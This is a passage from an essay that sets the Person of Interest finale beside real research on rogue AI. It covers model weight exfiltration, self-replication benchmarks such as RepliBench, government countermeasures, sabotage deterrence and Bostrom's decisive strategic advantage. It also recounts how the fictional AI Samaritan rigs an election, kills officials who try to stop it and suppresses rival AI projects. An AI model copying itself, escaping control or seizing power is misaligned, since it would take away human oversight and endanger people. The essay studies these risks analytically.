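The surviving copy had the Machine's basic rules but not its memories. Before it died, the original left a tape recording in the station to tell its successor who it was and what it had learned about people. The recording was necessary because a Machine restarted without context could mistake its friends for murderers, as it had during Finch's earlier repair in "SNAFU."

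The transmission is the least plausible step for a large system. Sending the 700 gigabytes of a model like DeepSeek's V3 in the three minutes that Reese had would need a link of about 31 gigabits per second (700 × 8 ÷ 180). At an ordinary 100 megabits per second, the upload would take more than fifteen hours. A decommissioned satellite would also have nowhere to store the model and almost no computing hardware to run it on. Real defenders can take advantage of slow transfers. In May 2025, Anthropic described limits on how fast data can leave the systems holding its models, so that staff would have time to notice a theft.

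### Why did the Machine's copy win?

Before Finch sent the copy, he objected that the Machine had never won any of his isolated simulations. Something about the copy or the conditions must have changed since then.

In the episode, the Machine answers only that it does not have the option of losing. The Workprint's *'Person of Interest': "Return 0" Review* reports the same exchange as having "no other choice but to win". The line suits the character but is a poor explanation, because a program built to win a simulated battle already fights as well as it can unless its rules limit it, and higher stakes do not make it stronger.

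The creators gave other reasons after the broadcast, in an interview with Fowler and Goldman (2016) for IGN. Asked whether the Machine had been capable of winning all along, Nolan credited "all that relentless training", meaning the simulations. Plageman added that the virus had weakened Samaritan enough to make the two more evenly matched. Nolan compared the two AIs to champions fighting in place of armies, and said the Machine was bound to win once both had shrunk to their essence.

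Plageman's point explains why the Machine's side could risk the fight. Samaritan's data centres and surveillance were gone, and only a small copy of it remained. But the two copies had also been on an equal footing in Finch's cage, and that had not helped the Machine.

Training is more promising, but losing every game would make it difficult. Many learning programs improve by comparing the result of a game with the result they predicted. Once such a program predicts a loss every time, further losses give it nothing to correct, so ten billion identical defeats would teach it very little. It could still learn from a more detailed score, such as how long it survived or how much damage it did. It is unclear from the summaries whether Finch's simulations used one.

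Fans prefer to credit Root's program. TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 13* says the Machine won because Root had given it defences it lacked during the simulations. The program comes up in Root's last conversation with Finch, but its role in the satellite is the fans' inference. This is the best of the explanations because it changes the Machine's restraint, which most likely caused the defeats. It requires Finch to have activated the program off screen, which is easy to believe because he had just sworn to kill Samaritan.

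Timing may also have helped the Machine. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Samaritan's copy was still starting up when the Machine's copy attacked. In the cage, both were presumably fully running when each battle began.

### What it cost

The original Machine died, along with all its memories of the people it had watched. Root, Reese, Elias and Greer were also dead. The Person of Interest Wiki also lists an unknown number of people harmed by the virus's side effects.

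Those effects were worldwide. Markets fell, the banking system collapsed, and news reports described riots. After a week the authorities had contained the virus and restored most of the country's networks. Nolan told TVLine that the world could recover from the damage.

Real outages suggest that recovery would take longer than one week. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of those in use. CrowdStrike published a fix within hours and no data was lost, but airlines still cancelled thousands of flights and some companies needed days to recover. The NotPetya malware, which did destroy data, hit far fewer companies than ICE-9 would have, yet the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion. A virus that stopped the world's banks would also stop wages, food deliveries and the payments that keep hospitals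 supplied, and some of the deaths would come well after the networks were back.

Summaries disagree on whom the government blames. One page of Person of Interest Wiki says that Senator Garrison "is held accountable", while another says the government blames China. TVmaze's scene-by-scene account may explain both claims. Garrison tells a committee that the attack came from China, and the chairwoman replies that they know Northern Lights was to blame. He answers that the programme has shut down and its staff have moved elsewhere. TV Tropes also says that the officials see through his story. The government therefore officially blames China, though the officials believe Northern Lights was responsible. None of the detailed accounts mentions a punishment for Garrison.

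The series does not address how dangerous that lie is. An American cruise missile had just destroyed a building in Manhattan, the world's banks had failed, and a senator was blaming a nuclear-armed country.

### Could a government do the same?

Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, examined the closest real equivalent in what he called a preliminary study, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). His scenario is an AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat to people or to the survival of governments. He considered three measures that one country could take quickly and alone: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and a specialised AI sent to fight the rogue one.

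An *electromagnetic pulse* is a burst of energy that drives damaging currents through wires and electronics. A nuclear weapon exploded high above the atmosphere produces one over a very wide area. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, and streetlights failed in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. The pulse would be less selective than ICE-9 because it would damage hospitals, water pumps and power stations along with the data centres. It might also provoke nuclear retaliation, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), a summary of the study. Other governments would see a nuclear launch and have minutes to guess its purpose. The pulse could also fail to destroy its target, since the Federal Reserve's real gold vault is about 24 metres underground, where rock and steel would shield a server.

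The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks that exchange information about which addresses they can reach, so no single switch can turn it off. Egypt's government cut off most of the country in January 2011 by ordering a handful of providers to disconnect, and restored the connection after about five days. Nobody can give such an order to the whole world. Deep News describes a complete shutdown as nearly impossible without devastating economic consequences. Even if it worked, it would only separate the copies of the AI, which could keep running wherever they had power and reconnect when the network returned. Samaritan's backup in the vault was designed to survive such a shutdown.

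The remaining option is a *tool AI*, a system built for one narrow job, in this case hunting down the rogue AI's copies or crowding them off the computers they use. This most resembles the fight in the satellite, but a hunter strong enough to win might not be safe to release and could become the next emergency. Finch could send the Machine because he had spent fourteen years teaching it and had watched it accept its own destruction. A government in a crisis would probably have to rely on a program that nobody had tested against such an opponent.

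According to Deep News, none of these options is a reliable solution. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan* reports that Vermeer concludes we are unprepared for a malicious AI that has spread around the world.

Vermeer and three RAND colleagues ran an exercise four times on what officials would do in the first hours of such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants played the President's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security, discuss courses of action and recommend one. In "return 0", only Finch's group does this work, and officials don't appear until a week later, when there is nothing left to decide.

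Gruetzemacher divides such incidents by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Samaritan's defeat belongs in the costly group, but only because the Machine existed. For the impossible cases, he wants governments to invest in resilience in advance by restricting what an AI could attack. For example, if a sailor had needed to turn a key by hand to launch the missile, Samaritan could not have fired it, and Reese might have survived.

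### Can AI systems copy themselves?

All of this matters most if an AI can spread. Samaritan copies itself freely, but real systems have had more trouble doing so.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a set of tests called RepliBench in April 2025. Sid Black, Asa Cooper Stickland and their colleagues split self-replication into four abilities: getting money and computers, stealing the model's own *weights* (the learned numbers that make it work), installing them on a new computer, and staying there. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them.

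The models could rent computers from cloud companies, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights protected by simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks some suppliers require and to set up copies that would keep running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. On the hardest versions, that fell to 9 of the 20. Black and his colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

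That measure is generous because a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time on a single try will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Counting this way makes sense if the AI can fail nine times unnoticed, since it then needs only one success. It makes less sense if the first mistake sets off an alarm, because the AI then needs to be reliable.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the success rate on its self-replication tests at about 5 per cent in 2023 and 60 per cent in 2025. The institute judged that an attempt would still be unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and it had not seen models try to copy themselves spontaneously. An AI would also have to complete every step. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four independent stages and only one try at each, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of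 the time (0.6⁴).

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reached a more alarming conclusion from an easier test. They reported in March 2025 that 11 of 32 AI systems could create a working copy of themselves without human help, some of them small enough for a personal computer. But these systems had access to their own files and instructions to replicate. Copying files they already had is much easier than stealing them from a guarded data centre and finding somewhere to run them.

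Later models are much better at hacking and at long tasks, so the 2025 figures are best taken as a minimum. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can download them without having to steal them, and nobody can recall the copies. In November 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, considered whether such copies could support themselves. It found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue AIs that paid for computers through fraud and hid from the authorities. METR was reasoning about future systems and did not test any existing one.

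### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government might do better to stop a dangerous system before anyone finishes it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to do this to one another. They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that should deter it from trying.

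The methods range from spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to open attacks on power supplies and, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. They want states to make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and sharing enough information for others to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one.

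The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that the approach has an observability problem, since a clever software improvement may leave nothing for a satellite to photograph. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one large project in twenty is close to superintelligence, and that spies correctly flag 80 per cent of those but also flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 40 dangerous and 95 harmless ones. If states sabotaged every flagged project, about seven in ten attacks would hit a harmless one.

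Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, but the proposal requires a state to strike first, perhaps on the territory of a nuclear power, over a danger it cannot be sure of. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the proposal needed clearer and earlier limits, because a rival that waits until AI systems are improving themselves may act too late.

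The effects of sabotage are also temporary. Stuxnet, a virus discovered in 2010, crossed an air gap into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on USB drives, and destroyed about a thousand centrifuges, which Iran then replaced. A state relying on such attacks would have to keep finding new ways in as long as the other side kept rebuilding.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence does not need perfect information or exact limits, and that the proposal should be judged against the alternatives, including an unrestrained race. The reply is strongest on information, since AI companies employ thousands of people and are attractive targets for foreign spies. It is weaker on the risk of war. Deterrence can work with vague limits when both sides are cautious, but a leader who believes a rival is months from permanent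 supremacy has a strong reason to take risks.

In *Person of Interest*, sabotage also gets harder once the system exists. For a few months in early 2014, Samaritan depended on one stolen chip design, six generators and a congressman's vote. By November 2015 it had a spare copy in a vault, so destroying its data centres was no longer enough. Threatening to destroy them would not have deterred it much either, because the copy would have survived, much as a nuclear power's submarines would survive an attack on its missiles on land. Finch never made such a threat. Samaritan learned of the virus only when he was already inside Fort Meade, so the virus could not have deterred it before then.

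## Did Samaritan ever hold a decisive strategic advantage?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom says an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". An actor with such a lead may choose not to use it, or may try and fail through bad luck, so Samaritan's defeat does not prove that it never had one.

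### How a leader pulls away

Bostrom's argument begins with *takeoff*, the climb from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. He expresses its speed as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

*Optimisation power* is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and *recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve further. At first human researchers supply almost all the effort. Later the system may become good enough to do most of this work itself, and each improvement then adds to the effort behind the next. Progress accelerates unless the remaining problems get harder just as quickly.

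Whether the leading project gets far ahead of its rivals depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the gap between projects. In past technology races, the runner-up was often a few months to a few years behind. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union did, while the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb. If an AI project has a six-month lead and takeoff lasts a week, it will have a superintelligence before its rival's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival will reach each stage six months later, and the two takeoffs will overlap for most of the decade.

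Bostrom therefore expects a takeoff of days or less to produce one winner, and a takeoff of decades to leave several projects competing. He thinks a takeoff of months or years could go either way. Rivals can narrow the gap by copying or spying, and the leader can widen it by keeping its work secret.

Whoever holds a decisive strategic advantage must still decide to use it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it did not try to preserve its monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union. Bostrom thinks an AI would have fewer reasons to hold back. Governments contain factions, and their leaders have scruples and doubt their own strength. Most people would also refuse to stake everything they have on an even chance of ruling the world. An AI that values resources in proportion to their quantity would take that bet whenever winning more than doubled what it had.

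Almost any goal would also give the AI a reason to stop its rivals, since a rival might shut it down or take resources it wants. Waiting would make rivals harder to stop. Bostrom concludes that a leader with a decisive advantage would probably suppress its competitors and form a singleton.

### Samaritan at the height of its power

Samaritan fits the last part of this argument much better than the first. The series shows little of the rapid self-improvement that drives Bostrom's takeoff, but once Samaritan is running, it starts removing anyone who might compete with it or stop it.

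In "Prophets", Samaritan took control of a state government. Simon Lee, the pollster for New York's governor, James Murray, predicted that Murray would win re-election by 52 to 48. Samaritan tampered with the data, and Murray lost by the same margin. Real pollsters sometimes miss by as much as Lee's eight points, so Murray accepted his defeat and only Lee insisted that there had been fraud.

Finch and Root assumed that Samaritan wanted the winner, Michelle Perez, in office, so they tried to blackmail her into resigning. She then collapsed and died at a public ceremony. Her deputy, Nick Dawson, took over, and Greer visited him soon afterwards. If the blackmail had worked, Dawson would presumably have become governor anyway. Finch saved Lee's life by persuading him that his figures were wrong, and Samaritan then stopped treating Lee as a threat.

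Samaritan blocked a rival surveillance network and other people's AI research ("Panopticon", "Nautilus", "Pretenders"), which is the suppression that Bostrom predicts. Suppression is easiest at an early stage, because an unfinished competitor has offices, investors and staff with known addresses. Samaritan could find none of these for the Machine.

The Correction turned the same methods on people, including Samaritan's own partners in government ("YHWH"). Control feared a terrorist attack on 6 May 2015 and discovered that Samaritan had forged a memo in her name. She and Grice raided a house in Washington and found a propane tank and signs that someone had taken several others. She asked Garrison to shut Samaritan down, but he would not believe that Decima was planning an attack.

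Control then held Greer at gunpoint at Fort Meade. She concluded from a slip he made that the target of the suspected bomb plot was the Supreme Court, which was about to hear a case on surveillance, and sent Grice to evacuate it. Greer told her there was no bomb plot. Samaritan had been testing people to decide whom to eliminate for the good of society, and she had failed. His men took her away and killed Grice. The Samaritan sniper who killed Dominic also badly wounded Elias.

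A year earlier, officials could still have shut Samaritan out by ending its trial. By this point, the official who wanted to stop it was a prisoner, and the senator who could have helped her had refused. Samaritan had also just driven the Machine from the grid, so for a short time no government agency or working AI stood in its way.

### What Samaritan could not do

Even then, Samaritan could not recognise the people most determined to destroy it, because the blind spot still hid Finch, Reese and Root. It also relied on government surveillance feeds. Senator Garrison refused to cut them, but a more suspicious senator might have done so. Samaritan could perhaps then have stolen the data.

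Samaritan's dependence on human assets is a weaker objection. Every ruler depends on other people to carry out orders, and in Bostrom's argument an AI does not need robots if it can hire, persuade or deceive people. Samaritan did all three, and its thousands of assets rarely turned against it.

The definition also requires world domination, but most of what Samaritan does on screen happens in the United States, where it controls a New York governor and a US senator. It has data centres abroad, but the main plot never shows it subduing China or Russia, whose nuclear weapons could have destroyed many of those centres.

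### The world without the Machine

The best evidence that Samaritan could have gone further is the simulation of a world without the Machine, which the Machine showed Finch before he released ICE-9 (".exe"). In that world, Ingram was alive, as was Joss Carter, a detective and ally of the group who dies in the third season. But Shaw was still killing for the government, and Reese had rescued his former girlfriend from her violent husband, then lost her and killed himself a few months later.

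Samaritan existed in this world too, and nobody opposed it. Root worked for Greer, who sent her to kill Garrison when he began to worry about what Samaritan was for.

The Machine had a reason to be honest, since its argument led towards its own destruction, but its forecast could still be wrong. It had also selected these scenes to help Finch decide whether to release the virus. The simulation covers well over a decade and depends on many guesses about what people would have done. If it depended on ten independent events and the Machine had a 90 per cent chance of predicting each one correctly, the whole story would have only about a 35 per cent chance of being right (0.9¹⁰). The model of Samaritan was probably the weakest part, because the Machine had never been able to inspect the full system.

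Without a working Machine in 2005, officials would have had strong reason to let Claypool finish Samaritan, which might then have arrived nine years earlier and belonged to the NSA. This makes the Machine's claim that Samaritan would have existed anyway more believable, but it makes Greer's control of Samaritan less so. Greer also won over the real government by exploiting a scandal about the Machine, which could not have happened if the Machine had never existed.

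Even in the simulation, Greer thought one senator's doubts justified a murder. Plageman, who directed the episode, later spoke of imagining a world in which Samaritan had "become more dominant", which is less than complete domination.

### A wasted advantage or none at all?

The strongest case that Samaritan had a decisive advantage is in May 2015, when the Machine was in a briefcase and could not compute anything, Control was a prisoner, and Garrison still trusted Decima. On this reading, Samaritan lost through carelessness. It never searched its servers for tampering and left ICE-9 within Finch's reach, and Greer twice tried to recruit Finch instead of killing him immediately.

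The opposite reading is that Samaritan's lead was never decisive, because one virus could undo it. A country that could conquer all its neighbours except one, whose single weapon would destroy it, could not dominate the region. Samaritan was in the same position if the American military had ICE-9 throughout the war. Its advantage lasted only while Finch's principles kept him from using such a weapon, and he abandoned them on the day Root died.

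Taken too far, that argument implies that nobody could ever have a decisive advantage, because some unknown weapon might defeat any power. A fairer test is whether an opponent who understood the situation had a realistic chance with the means available. The government had the virus but did not know it was at war. Finch did know, and he had the Machine to help him steal the virus.

By this test, Samaritan had a nearly decisive advantage over the American government for as long as officials remained ignorant. Its advantage over the Machine was very large but not decisive. The simulation in ".exe" is therefore plausible in outline, since it removes the Machine, the one opponent that knew enough to fight.

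### Would gradual progress keep rivals close?

Many researchers doubt that any AI project could get as far ahead as Bostrom imagines. They argue that sudden jumps in technology are rare and that a single project is unlikely to produce more inventions than the rest of the world combined. They expect something closer to the Industrial Revolution, in which many firms and countries advanced together by trading and copying. If one did get ahead, the others could unite against it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom proponents often cite, expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

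Gradual progress can still be fast. In a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, described by the blog Astral Codex Ten, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's forecast for the sake of argument but still saw at least a 30 per cent chance that one project, or one AI, would become able to take over the world. He used the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. He estimated that Germany in 1939 would have had that kind of edge over the entire world of 1910. He thought that on several occasions in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered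 the world of 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead shrinks from 30 years to between three years and about four months.

A project could build such a lead without out-inventing everyone else, because it could use every public discovery as well as its own secret ones, while each rival had the same public discoveries and fewer secret ones. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaked far more than one AI project would.

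In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew a central part of the argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas that its closest rival lacks, and the rival discovers 100 ideas a year, so the leader is one year ahead. If everyone then works ten times faster, the rival needs only about five weeks to find 100 ideas. The lead required for domination also falls tenfold, from 30 years to three, so the leader still has one thirtieth of the lead it needs.

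To keep its one-year lead, the project would need 1,000 secret ideas. It might do this if it made most of its own progress and shared none of it. If 90 per cent of its new ideas came from public research, its lead in time would be much shorter. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing about 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

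The review also reports that Christiano found a decisive lead plausible for a major power, but not for a company. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, probably already under the control of its own AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery". Decima fits this description well, since Greer got the United States' feeds without having to defeat it, and he took orders from Samaritan as soon as it was running.

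### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might also gain the advantage without attacking or deceiving anyone. Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, examines this route. Today countries tend to grow at a roughly constant percentage rate, so if two economies grow equally fast, the larger one keeps the same proportional lead. AI could change this if a country can turn its output into more artificial workers, who produce more output and so more workers. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger.

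Forethought represents this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the strength of the feedback. The table uses invented figures, with k = 0.01 and one country starting at twice the size of the other.

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
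| 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
| 49 | 100 | 2 | 98% |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so real limits must eventually stop the process. Forethought also acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to accelerate growth significantly.

Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow all the others on its own. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past that mark. The United States would also have to accept losses while it learned to make things it now imports, such as the Dutch machines that chip factories need.

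Forethought's most convincing objection is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. The leader has to discover each technology, while others can buy a product and take it apart, hire people who know how it works, or steal the plans. Companies in the leading country would also compete to sell their AI abroad. German factories, for example, could use American AI to build advanced robots in Germany. Forethought concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Samaritan acted more directly, attacking the people who might have competed with it.

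A single company is a less likely candidate. Forethought values the rest of the world's productive physical capital at about 400 trillion dollars. If a company had a monopoly on advanced AI and one trillion dollars of self-replicating machinery that doubled every month, its machinery would exceed that value in nine months (2⁹ = 512). Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI was closer to one doubling a year, although he later thought faster growth was more plausible.

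### How large are real leads in 2026?

Leads between published AI models are short. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The seventeen models that took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 held it for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, was 98 days. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within its margin of error, so a stricter count would make some of these leads longer.

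The turnover also makes companies look less secure than they were. The model o1 replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so the company held first place for 194 days in a row. More recently, in October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were sharing first place. On a separate index by the firm Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

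Models whose weights anyone can download are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026, or six if a model had to score strictly higher than the one it was catching. The average had been three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best systems.

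Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer delay in cybersecurity. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured individual models in December and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leaders and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and fourteen months.

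Kokotajlo estimated that a project would need a lead of three years if progress were 10 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, and four months if it were 100 times faster. A seven-month lead would therefore be enough only towards the fast end of his range, and a seven-week lead would be too short anywhere in it. None of these gaps looks decisive at the present pace of progress.

### If AI research speeds itself up

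A short lead can matter much more when progress is faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some measure of AI ability doubles every four months and one company is seven weeks ahead. Its systems are about 1.3 times as capable as its rival's. If both companies' AI researchers then cut the doubling time to two weeks and the lead stays at seven weeks, the leader's systems will be about 11 times as capable. Kokotajlo's correction implies that the leader would have to make most of its progress in secret to keep that lead.

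Commenters on his review suggested that secrecy might hold because spies and leaks depend on people, who will not necessarily work faster when AI research does. A rival would then know less of what the leader knew at any given moment. Kokotajlo agreed that this made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads.

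There are early signs that research is accelerating. METR assessed the pace of AI research at Anthropic in November 2026. According to a summary by the website Globaia, it found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, and it considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. METR studied only one company and urged caution because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

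Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Kokotajlo's argument depends on this kind of hoarding, which keeps outsiders from judging by public rankings how far ahead a company's private research is.
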